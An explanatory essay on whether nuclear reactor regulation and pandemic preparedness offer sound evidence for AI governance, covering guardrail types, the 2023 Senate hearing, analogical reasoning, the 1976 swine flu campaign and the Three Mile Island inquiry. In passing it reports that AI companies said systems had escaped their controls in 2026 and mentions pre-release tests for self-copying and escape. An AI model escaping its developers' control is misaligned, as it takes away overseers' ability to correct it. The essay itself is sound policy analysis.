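# Nuclear power regulation and pandemic preparedness as evidence about governing AI

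## The two analogies and the claims they are used to support

Civil nuclear power generates electricity from controlled nuclear fission. A failed reactor can spread radioactive material over a wide area, so countries that run reactors have an agency that decides who may build one, where, and on what conditions. Pandemic preparedness is the work governments and international bodies do before an outbreak, including disease surveillance, response plans, stockpiles of masks and drugs, emergency laws, and vaccine research. People now regularly cite both histories in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters of government regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time, point to reactors that seldom fail or to warnings that officials ignored before COVID-19. Opponents point to reactors that were never built and to what they regard as the excesses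 of lockdown.

These are all arguments by analogy. The speaker applies a lesson from a past case (the source case) to a new one (the target case), here AI. The lesson is usually a judgment about guardrails, a loose term for any rule, institution or practice meant to keep a technology or hazard from causing serious harm. Reactor licences and mask stockpiles are both guardrails, but the success of one is poor evidence that the other works.

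### Five kinds of guardrail

Licensing before use means nobody may operate a technology until a regulator has approved it, with the burden of proof on the applicant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews a reactor's design, its site and the company that wants to run it before any fuel is loaded. Drug approval works similarly. When a senator asked the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in May 2023 which rules AI needed, the first he listed was a safety review like the US Food and Drug Administration's, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Licensing can stop a bad design before it hurts anyone, but it can also delay a good one, and it works only if the regulator knows in advance what to test for.

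Inspection in use follows licensing, because parts wear out and staff develop habits that no designer foresaw. The NRC therefore stations resident inspectors at operating plants. Marcus's second request to the senators was for similar oversight of AI, by a nimble agency that would monitor systems after release and could recall them.

Under industry self-policing, firms set standards and check one another without waiting for the state to order it. US nuclear utilities do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they created in December 1979 to inspect one another's plants. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), the policy scholar David Victor mentions two proposals for AI versions of self-policing. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, sketched a scheme modeled on self-regulation in finance.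 In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "embedded evaluators", outside safety assessors who work inside an AI company.

Liability applies after harm occurs, when injured people sue and prosecutors bring charges, but the prospect of paying makes firms more careful beforehand. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham asked Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whether someone harmed by its product could sue. Altman first called the legal question outside his field, then agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility. *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote in September 2026 that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous or unvetted products. Liability is weaker when a harm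 is so large that no firm could pay for it, as nuclear law shows. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance and pay into a common pool, and in return caps what they owe after an accident.

The remaining kind, readiness to respond, is based on the assumption that some harm will get past everything else. It includes surveillance, stockpiles and rehearsed plans. Most pandemic preparedness is of this kind, because a virus that jumps from an animal to a person has no manufacturer to license or sue. In the AI debate, this readiness is usually called resilience. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that governments should invest heavily in it, because whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability depends partly on how well society has prepared. The essay is a response to the journalist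 Derek Thompson, who thinks the risks of AI are unusual enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products at all.

The two cases are therefore evidence about different guardrails. Civil nuclear power has a long record of licensing, inspection and peer review. Pandemics provide much more evidence about readiness and about how officials behave when a threat is uncertain and growing.

### The institutions and the accidents

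The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, is the United Nations agency for health. It can advise and coordinate, but it cannot order a lockdown or send investigators into a country that refuses them. Its main legal instrument is the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that took its modern form in 2005. The regulations require almost every state to maintain disease surveillance and to notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. WHO's director-general can then declare one, as he did for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. A state that reports late faces no fine or sanction under the regulations.

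The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates to 1957, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from civil programmes to weapons. In a separate role, it publishes safety standards for reactors and sends review teams to countries that invite them. It does not license reactors and cannot shut them down; national regulators hold those powers. In the United States, the regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, an agency that had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

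The first of the three accidents that dominate the history happened on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactivity, and most later health studies found no detectable effect on people living nearby. The accident still caused considerable public alarm. *The China Syndrome*, a Hollywood film about a reactor accident, had opened 12 days earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times, and added to the alarm. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year.

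The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. On 26 April 1986, a reactor there surged out of control during a test and exploded. It had no Western-style containment building, and the fire sent radioactive material across much of Europe. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths range from thousands to tens of thousands. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down, and more than 100,000 people left their homes.

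These three accidents happened in different countries, under different regulators and in reactors of different designs. None of them settles whether nuclear regulation works in general, though people cite all three as if they did.

### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Debates about AI often conflate nuclear reactors with nuclear bombs. At the 2023 hearing, for example, Graham said the atom bomb has put a cloud over humanity, and within a few sentences he had moved on to nuclear power as a possible answer to climate change and then to the NRC and its licences.

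Nuclear power and nuclear weapons share their physics and part of their supply chain, but they differ in most of what matters to a regulator. The uranium in ordinary reactor fuel is roughly 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, the fissile isotope, compared with about 90 per cent in weapons-grade uranium, and a power reactor cannot explode like a bomb. The danger from a reactor is an accident, which its owner badly wants to avoid and which domestic licensing, inspection and peer review address. Weapons are dangerous because a government may use them deliberately, or come to believe that it must. Governments address this risk through treaties, export controls, safeguards inspections and deterrence. The absence of a nuclear attack for eighty years is therefore not evidence that the NRC kept reactors safe, nor is a clean record at American power plants evidence that arms control works.

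Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI lacks the separation between civil and weapons uses found in nuclear technology. A country can run a light-water reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and the United States has agreements with nearly fifty countries meant to keep civil programmes from contributing to weapons. AI models have no comparable separation, since a system that helps a chemist design a drug may also help someone else make a neurotoxin. The nuclear separation is somewhat less clear than they suggest, because France extracts plutonium for civil fuel and centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Still, an inspector can look for enrichment beyond what a reactor needs, whereas a harmful use of a general-purpose model may differ from a harmless one by a single request.

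### From the 2023 hearing to September 2026

The comparisons became common within two weeks in May 2023. On 16 May, Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Graham said that anyone building a nuclear power plant needs a licence from a commission, which also governs how the plant is built, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for this. He was "enthusiastic" about a dedicated agency and agreed that it should be able to revoke a licence.

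When Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for specific rules, Altman proposed that a new agency license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities. Before release, models would have to pass set tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping their developer's control, and independent experts would then audit the results. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), and that the models of the day did not need them. The Associated Press (2023) reported that he also cited the UN's nuclear agency as a precedent. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with the whole approach and wanted existing agencies to regulate particular uses of AI.

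Six days later Altman and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They called nuclear energy a commonly used example of a technology whose dangers demand action in advance, and they proposed "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI projects. Their agency would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The IAEA has no comparable authority over reactors. The proposal combines the IAEA's international reach with a national regulator's licensing powers, and neither body has ever had both. It would also have exempted models below a high capability threshold, including everything then on the market, from licences and audits.

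A one-sentence statement released on 30 May called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories at its release. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among them, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. The statement ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a danger, but it does not mention nuclear power or include any view on which guardrails worked. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, argued that AI developers needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb. He also argued that it was not too early to build guardrails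 for AI, since the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19.

Altman's own enthusiasm had faded by May 2025, when he asked another Senate committee for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Lima-Strong (2025), writing in *Transcript*, described the hearing as a notable shift in posture for some of the industry's leaders.

The comparisons returned in September 2026, as AI companies reported that systems had escaped their controls and several of their chief executives asked for regulation or a slower pace. Victor's article on nuclear self-regulation appeared on 23 September, and Michael Lind's essay likening fear of AI extinction to a COVID-19 panic followed a day later. The columnist Thomas Friedman used the pandemic to argue the opposite that same month. On 29 September Victor spoke on KPBS radio in *What can nuclear power's past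 tell us about AI safety?*, a day after news that OpenAI would hold back its latest model over safety concerns.

### The five claims

People who use the two histories mostly make one of five claims.

1. Strict regulation made reactors safe, so it can make AI safe. Graham's exchange with Altman is the plainest instance, although Graham took the success of reactor licensing for granted and neither man offered an accident rate. The claim needs two things to be true, that reactors are safe and that the rules made them so. Better designs, the owners' fear of losing a costly plant, or pressure from other firms might also explain a good record, and Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, gives much of the credit to peer review within the industry.

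2. Strict regulation stifled nuclear power and would stifle AI. Faster, Please!'s *The axis of US decline*, a newsletter essay in favour of faster technological progress, comes close to this. It complains that the same activists now oppose nuclear power, AI and the data centres that AI runs on, and it treats Three Mile Island as more or less the end of American nuclear expansion in the twentieth century. That puts the blame on an accident and on campaigners. For the charge against the rules themselves one can turn to Breakthrough Journal's *Five “Pro-Nuclear But” Myths*, which blames a generation of decline partly on "regulations that have stifled innovation", in an argument about energy policy.

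3. Nuclear power shows that a society can restrain a valuable technology. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has used nuclear energy as one of several examples against the view that nobody can slow a profitable technology down.

4. COVID-19 shows that institutions ignore warnings. Friedman, in *It’s Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, calls the pandemic "a failure of imagination": experts had prepared in theory, and few of them pictured a respiratory virus that would kill millions and drag down the world economy for years. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, had drawn lessons for AI from the slow response in the pandemic's first months. Failing to imagine a danger and ignoring a warning about it are different faults, with different remedies. Someone who never imagined the danger needs better forecasts. An official who had the forecast and left it in a drawer needs a reason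 to act on it.

5. COVID-19 shows that fear produces hasty, harmful rules. Lind's title makes the comparison, and Bate, in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, works it out for the Brownstone Institute, a campaigning opponent of COVID-19 restrictions. In Bate's account governments faced incomplete data and repeatedly chose the most drastic measures, on the strength of worst-case models. They sidelined dissenters and let emergency powers harden into policy. He expects the same of anyone who oversees AI, since an institution that believes the stakes are existential gets more credit for certainty than for correcting its mistakes.

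The claim that regulation stifled nuclear power and the claim that nuclear power proves restraint possible both assume that the world could have had many more reactors, at a price people would have paid, if safety rules and public opposition had not prevented it. People who make the first claim argue that this deprived the world of cheap, clean electricity, and they advise governments to leave AI alone. Those who make the second argue that a society can decline a profitable technology when it is frightened enough, and they advise governments that slowing AI is feasible. The two claims are compatible, since restraint could be possible and usually a mistake. Both would lose most of their support if reactors stalled for ordinary commercial reasons, such as construction costs that would have risen under any rules or electricity demand that fell short of forecasts, because rules and opposition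 would then have prevented few reactors.

The two claims about COVID-19 can easily both be true, though they look like opposites, because they concern different periods. The claim about ignored warnings concerns the years before the outbreak and its first weeks, and the claim about hasty rules concerns the months that followed. A government that prepared badly may even be more likely to adopt blunt measures later, because it has nothing better ready.

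## When a past case counts as evidence about a new technology

Each of the five claims concludes that something that happened with reactors or a virus will, or could, happen with AI. In the standard form philosophers give such arguments, the source case and the target case are alike in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and so the target probably has it too. The conclusion never follows with certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for telling valid analogical inferences from invalid ones. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, reviewing Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, calls these arguments much weaker than deductive or statistical ones. People typically use them, he adds, in fields they do not yet understand well enough for anything better, and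 AI governance is one of those fields.

### Likenesses that produced the outcome

The economist John Maynard Keynes divided the material of an analogy into accepted similarities, accepted differences, and facts about the first case that may or may not hold for the second. Nuclear reactors and frontier AI are similar in that a small number of well-funded organisations build something that could harm people who never agreed to the risk. One difference is that an AI model, unlike a reactor, can be copied onto another company's computers. One unknown is how often AI evaluators can find a dangerous fault before a system is used, as reactor engineers often can.

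Counting the likenesses between two cases and subtracting the differences is a poor way to judge an analogy, because some likenesses have little bearing on the conclusion. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, but these features have little to do with life. A likeness can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which are more like Mars today than like the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But because cold hinders life, the lakes are weaker evidence for life on Mars today than for life on Mars back then.

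Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a stricter standard in 1966. The similarities must be causally connected to the feature we want to infer, and the new case must not lack anything essential to that connection. She also required similarities that people can observe directly, which would exclude good analogies in mathematics and physics. Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks even the causal requirement is somewhat too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. But he could test his prediction, and he ended his list by calling for the experiment, whereas a legislator deciding whether to license AI models has no test as quick or cheap.

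Bartha's own account sets two conditions. First, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the outcome in the source case. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, with no critical difference preventing it. These conditions give two tests for an argument about guardrails.

1. **Cause:** did the guardrail cause the outcome in the source case?
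2. **Conditions:** are the conditions that made it work present in the target case?

An argument can pass the test of cause but fail the test of conditions. One example is the argument that vaccination could eradicate influenza because it eradicated smallpox. Vaccination did cause the end of smallpox, but it succeeded partly because the smallpox virus lives only in people, whereas influenza also lives in birds and pigs.

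The tests apply only to analogies offered as evidence. People also use analogies to suggest ideas or explain an unfamiliar subject, and an analogy can do either well without proving anything. Hatz's review of nuclear analogies covers both of these uses.

### How much one good record is worth

An invented example shows how the tests affect the strength of the evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that licensing makes reactors safe. If it does, a good safety record over several decades is 90 per cent likely. If it does not, a good record is still 70 per cent likely, because owners do not want to lose expensive plants and bad accidents are rare anyway. The person then learns that the record is good.

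Imagine 200 countries, 100 with licensing that works and 100 with licensing that does nothing. Ninety of the first hundred have good records, and so do 70 of the others. Of the 160 countries with good records, 90 have licensing that works, which is 56 per cent. In symbols:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.5625

Decades of safe operation raise the belief that licensing is effective by only about six percentage points, because the chance of a good record without effective licensing is 70 per cent. If that chance were 10 per cent, the same record would raise the belief to 90 per cent. A speaker who cites a good record but doesn't discuss how likely it was without effective licensing has left out the number on which the argument depends.

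Suppose the person also starts out 50 per cent confident that licensing works for AI. If the nuclear case is relevant, licensing works for AI exactly when it works for reactors, so the person's confidence is the same for both. If the case is irrelevant, confidence in AI licensing stays at 50 per cent. The final confidence is the average of these two figures, weighted by the chance that the case is relevant.

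| Chance of a good record if licensing does nothing | Belief if the case is certainly relevant | Belief if it is 50% likely to be relevant | Belief if it is 20% likely to be relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 53% | 51% |
| 30% | 75% | 63% | 55% |
| 10% | 90% | 70% | 58% |

The columns show the test of conditions and the rows show the test of cause. If the person has doubts about both, they end at 51 per cent, almost where they began.

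A bad record would change this person's belief more than a good one. It is 10 per cent likely if licensing works and 30 per cent likely if it does not, so it would cut their belief that reactor licensing works from 50 to 25 per cent. The size of the change depends on the invented numbers, but a bad record will be the stronger evidence for any guardrail against rare events, because most people expect a long quiet period with or without the guardrail. Accidents are therefore worth studying closely, though anyone who cites one still has to show which guardrail failed.

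### Few cases, and how people choose them

On the same numbers, good records in ten independent countries would raise the belief about reactors from 50 to about 92 per cent. But the countries with reactors are not independent. Many bought or adapted designs from the same few manufacturers, and their regulators borrowed rules from one another, so ten good records may reflect one good design. Pandemics provide even fewer cases. A worldwide outbreak as deadly as COVID-19 happens perhaps once in several decades, and medicine, travel and politics are different each time.

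Researchers also cannot observe what would have happened to the American reactor fleet without the NRC. Instead, they compare countries with different rules, compare the same plants before and after a reform, or count the faults that inspectors caught. Each method leaves room for another explanation. Countries with strict rules may also have richer utilities, and a reform usually follows an accident that has already made everyone more careful.

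Another problem is that people choose past cases knowing how they turned out. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies that people have proposed for AI, enough for a supporter of strict rules and an opponent to each find one that suits their position. If an advocate would have found a favourable example whether or not regulation generally works, that example should not change anyone's belief about whether it does. The remedy is to define the group of cases first, for instance every technology that a country licensed before use, and then count the successes and failures.

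Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge a single case. In experiments in the 1970s, people who learned how an event had ended thought that ending had been more likely all along. The psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth found that their subjects generally could not tell how much the knowledge had changed their judgement. A reader who knows that COVID-19 killed millions will therefore see the warnings of 2019 as clearer than they were. Forecasters will also look foolish to readers who know that the feared epidemic never arrived, as American officials did after the swine flu scare of 1976.

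### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with influenza. One left his sickbed to join a forced march, then collapsed and died. The federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) found a swine flu virus in him and a few others. Scientists took it to be the type behind the 1918–19 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. According to Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009), nobody had seen swine flu in people since the 1920s, so most younger Americans probably had no immunity.

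What followed is unusually well documented because a later health secretary commissioned an account from two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt, who studied how presidents decide, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician. They interviewed the main participants for *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). The CDC's director, David Sencer, met his advisers on 10 March. By then, blood tests suggested that several hundred recruits had caught the virus, so it could pass between people, but no one had found it spreading outside the base. Most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent. Sencer gave no such figure in his memo to his superiors. He described a pandemic as a strong possibility, recalled the deaths of 1918, and recommended vaccinating the whole population at a cost of about $134 million.

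Officials described the threat with more certainty as the warning moved up through the government. David Mathews, secretary of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, told the White House budget office that the 1918 virus was returning and that projections showed it killing a million Americans that year. On 24 March President Gerald Ford consulted a group of scientists, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines, and then announced on television that the government would vaccinate everyone in the country. One of Sencer's advisers, Russell Alexander, had asked about making the vaccine and storing it until a second outbreak appeared, but Sencer and most of the others thought influenza would spread faster than health workers could give the injections.

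The campaign ran into trouble all summer. Field trials showed that one dose did not protect children well. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, and Congress hesitated to take on the liability. Then, in August, pneumonia killed people who had attended a veterans' convention in Philadelphia. It was what doctors now call Legionnaires' disease, but for a few days it looked as if it might be swine flu, and Congress quickly agreed that people injured by the vaccine should sue the government instead of the companies.

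Vaccination began on 1 October. In November doctors in Minnesota reported a case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which Joseph Califano, in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's book, describes as "an often paralyzing and sometimes killing side effect". Reports followed from other states, and the CDC found that the syndrome was more common among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people. Later studies estimated about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. When the government suspended the campaign on 16 December, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine and the pandemic had not come.

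The outcome alone does not show that the decision was wrong, though opponents of precaution can easily use this history. A 2 per cent chance of half a million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, and the vaccine caused roughly 400 extra cases of a syndrome that most patients survive, so making the vaccine was a reasonable bet. The stronger criticism is that officials decided in March both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone, when the second decision could have waited. They also named no date or evidence that would make them reconsider. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, wanted such programmes to include points for formal re-evaluation. Neustadt and Fineberg begin their book's closing chapter, *Reflections*, with the same subject.

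The episode then became a source case itself. In June 2009, as another swine flu spread, Government Executive ran an article on whether officials would repeat the mistakes of 1976. Unlike the 1976 virus, the 2009 virus did cause a pandemic.

### Testing the comparison with 1918

Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later set out a method for such moments in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Officials first write down what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. Only then do they list its likenesses to the past case and its differences from it. For March 1976 the lists might have looked like this:

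| List | Entries for March 1976 |
|---|---|
| Known | Swine flu had infected several hundred recruits at one base; one had died; nobody had found it spreading elsewhere |
| Unclear | Whether it would spread further, and how ill it would make ordinary people |
| Presumed | A virus related to that of 1918 would be as deadly; another pandemic was due, since they seemed to arrive about once a decade |
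| Likenesses to 1918 | A related virus; spread from person to person; cases among young soldiers |
| Differences from 1918 | No outbreak beyond one base; antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows influenza; time to make a vaccine; no world war moving troops between continents |

Everything alarming about the comparison is in the third row. The virus resembled the 1918 virus in the proteins that laboratories use to classify influenza, but nobody had shown that those proteins made the 1918 virus deadly. Bartha's first condition rules out this kind of similarity, which has no clear connection to the outcome. If anything, the evidence from Fort Dix suggested that the new virus was less deadly, with one death among several hundred infections. Writing the lists would also have prompted someone to ask why the comparison was with 1918 rather than with the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which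 were more recent and far milder.

Neustadt and May also proposed asking what new information would make you change course, a question they named after Alexander. An official who had answered it in March might have decided to reconsider after the Southern Hemisphere's winter. That winter passed without a swine flu epidemic, but the United States still began vaccinating in October.

The lists do not produce a probability, and people who already believe in a comparison will find more likenesses than differences. Decision-makers may also ignore a good list. In October 1964 George Ball, then under-secretary of state, wrote a long memorandum for President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers arguing that South Vietnam differed from South Korea, where the United States had fought a decade earlier with a United Nations mandate and a more stable local government. Johnson still sent troops the following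 year.

### How comparisons sway judgement

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) finds that Johnson's advisers, in reaching that decision, chose comparisons largely by surface likeness and by how easily the past event came to mind. They relied on Korea more than on any other comparison, and kept it when colleagues such as Ball pointed out the differences. It also influenced how they wanted to escalate. Because China had entered the Korean War, they preferred a gradual escalation that might not provoke it again. May had reached a similar conclusion in 1973. According to the summary of his work in *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024), policymakers tend to take the first comparison that occurs to them without testing whether it fits. Leaders can keep using one comparison for decades. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, notes that Harry Truman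 invoked the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler over Korea, Anthony Eden over Suez, John Kennedy over Cuba, Johnson over Vietnam and George Bush over the Persian Gulf.

Historical records cannot easily show that a comparison changed a decision, because a leader may choose the policy first and find a precedent for it afterwards. Experiments can test whether comparisons affect decisions by giving people the same problem with different comparisons. Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) did this with 42 political science students, who read about an invented international crisis and recommended a response. Some versions contained irrelevant details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and others contained details that recalled Vietnam. Students supported intervention more after the reminders of the world war. In two companion studies, 14 sportswriters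 and 18 college football coaches gave higher ratings to imaginary players whose descriptions contained an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. The samples are tiny, but the coaches and sportswriters were judging their own field, so ignorance cannot fully explain the results.

Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested a smaller influence, a single metaphor. Participants read a short report on rising crime in an invented city. The report called crime either a beast or a virus and was otherwise the same. Readers of the beast version were more likely to propose enforcement, such as more police, and less likely to propose social reform. Few thought the metaphor had influenced them. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported that people who could not remember the metaphor were affected as much as those who could, and that Republicans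 were less affected than others.

Attempts to repeat this result conflict. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments, two of which recorded people's preferences both before and after they read the text. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied with two new experiments in which the beast metaphor again produced more support for enforcement. They argued that public opinion on crime had shifted since their original studies, and that a supposedly neutral wording differs from a metaphorical one in other ways too. If changing one word has an effect, it is probably small and hard to reproduce.

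Larger studies have since tested full historical comparisons. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, gave 132 mostly Belgian students, and later 392 British adults, one of two texts that blamed the Second World War on either the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or appeasement at Munich. Participants then read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in its nuclear negotiations with Iran, and predicted what Iran would do. They tended to expect worse from Iran when the American approach matched the mistake they had just read about. Across these and two further experiments, the average effect was very small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. It was about a quarter of a standard deviation among people who knew less about the current situation.

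Blair and colleagues found a clearer effect when a president used the comparison openly. In three preregistered experiments with 4,444 Americans, the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher with a historical analogy than without one. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, worked about as well, and an appeal to gut feeling worked less well. The public seems to accept a historical comparison as a reason much like any other, which gives politicians some incentive to offer one but no incentive to check that it is sound.

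The evidence on AI is thinner. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected the metaphors that members of the public use for AI, but this cannot show how a metaphor affects a listener. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on surveys of 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Some participants read a short message about AI before answering questions, such as one describing AI as amplifying society's biases. The institute recommends defining AI plainly as a computer process that finds patterns in data, and reports that this made people less likely to think of it as conscious or always accurate. But it compared people who read a message with people who read nothing, so its surveys cannot fully separate the effect of particular words from that of reading about AI at all. Steen and colleagues found the same difficulty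 with crime.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, avoided that problem by comparing two versions of the same articles. One used human-like language, such as saying that models "think" and "make decisions", and the other described the same facts without it. They surveyed 718 US residents before and after each read one version, and the wording made little or no difference to views on loss of control, job replacement or safety testing. A separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a passage suggesting that its power may soon rival that of nuclear weapons, and their views shifted substantially. No group read those warnings without the nuclear comparison, so we can't tell how much of the shift, if any, was due to it.

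## What inquiries into nuclear accidents found about regulators

After a serious reactor accident, the government usually appoints investigators, and their reports are the fullest evidence about which guardrail failed. The guardrails considered here are licensing and inspection by a state regulator. Investigators can often read memos and control-room records that outsiders never see, and some can question witnesses under oath. How far to trust the investigators depends on who appointed them and what they could force people to hand over.

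### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 as the single US agency for everything nuclear. In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, and the AEC then had to both encourage the new industry and protect the public from it.

The two duties soon conflicted. In June 1956 the AEC's panel of outside safety advisers reported that it lacked enough evidence to be sure a reactor planned near Detroit would not endanger the public. The agency tried to keep this advice confidential and issued a construction permit two months later. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The advisers had not predicted that fault, so the accident does little to show they were right. The AEC's treatment of their advice is better evidence of a conflict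 of interest than the accident is.

Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, partly because of complaints about this conflict and partly because, after the 1973 oil embargo, it wanted an agency devoted to energy research. No major accident had prompted the change. Licensing and inspection went to the NRC, while research and weapons went to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy.

In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) say that regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, results from too little separation between regulators and promoters. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) uses the same history to warn against a single agency for all AI. It cites energy analysts who blame centralised authority in the AEC and NRC for slow reactor licensing. President Trump's 2025 executive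 orders similarly blamed the NRC for excessive caution. But a wide remit is a separate defect from a duty to promote the industry, which an agency with a narrow remit can also have.

### Three Mile Island

The NRC had existed for four years when Three Mile Island's second reactor melted down. Two weeks later President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College. Its members included a state governor, a sociologist, a professor of nuclear engineering, a union leader and a woman who lived near the plant. Congress gave the commission the power to subpoena witnesses and documents.

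The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the equipment was mostly not at fault. After the relief valve stuck open, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically, as designed. The operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, because a rising water level in one tank made them think the system had too much water. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived.

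The commission looked beyond operator error to the reasons for it. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. The combination of rising water level and falling pressure also confused the operators, and the training simulator could not reproduce it. Yet the plant's training met the NRC's standard, and its candidates had scored above the national average in the NRC's examinations, so the regulator had been testing for the wrong things.

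Operators had made the same mistake in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The same kind of valve stuck open and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in a memo that at full power, damage to the fuel would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable". An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns. The NRC published an account of the incident under the heading of valve malfunction and left out what the operators had done. One of its inspectors spent about five months trying to interest his superiors, then went directly to two of the agency's five commissioners. They met him a week before the accident at Three Mile Island, and no utility had received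 a warning by then.

The commission also criticised how the NRC licensed and inspected reactors. Applicants had to analyse accidents in which one part failed, but not those in which two failed independently. The strictest requirements covered only equipment labelled "safety-related". The relief valve lacked that label because operators could close a second valve behind it, and the second valve lacked it because the relief valve was in front of it. Shortly before the accident, the reactor's principal NRC inspector completed an inspection by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment.

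The commissioners concluded that the AEC's promotional outlook had survived the split. One serving NRC commissioner told them the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". They also thought the existing rules were so voluminous that companies had come to equate compliance with safety, so they did not simply want more rules.

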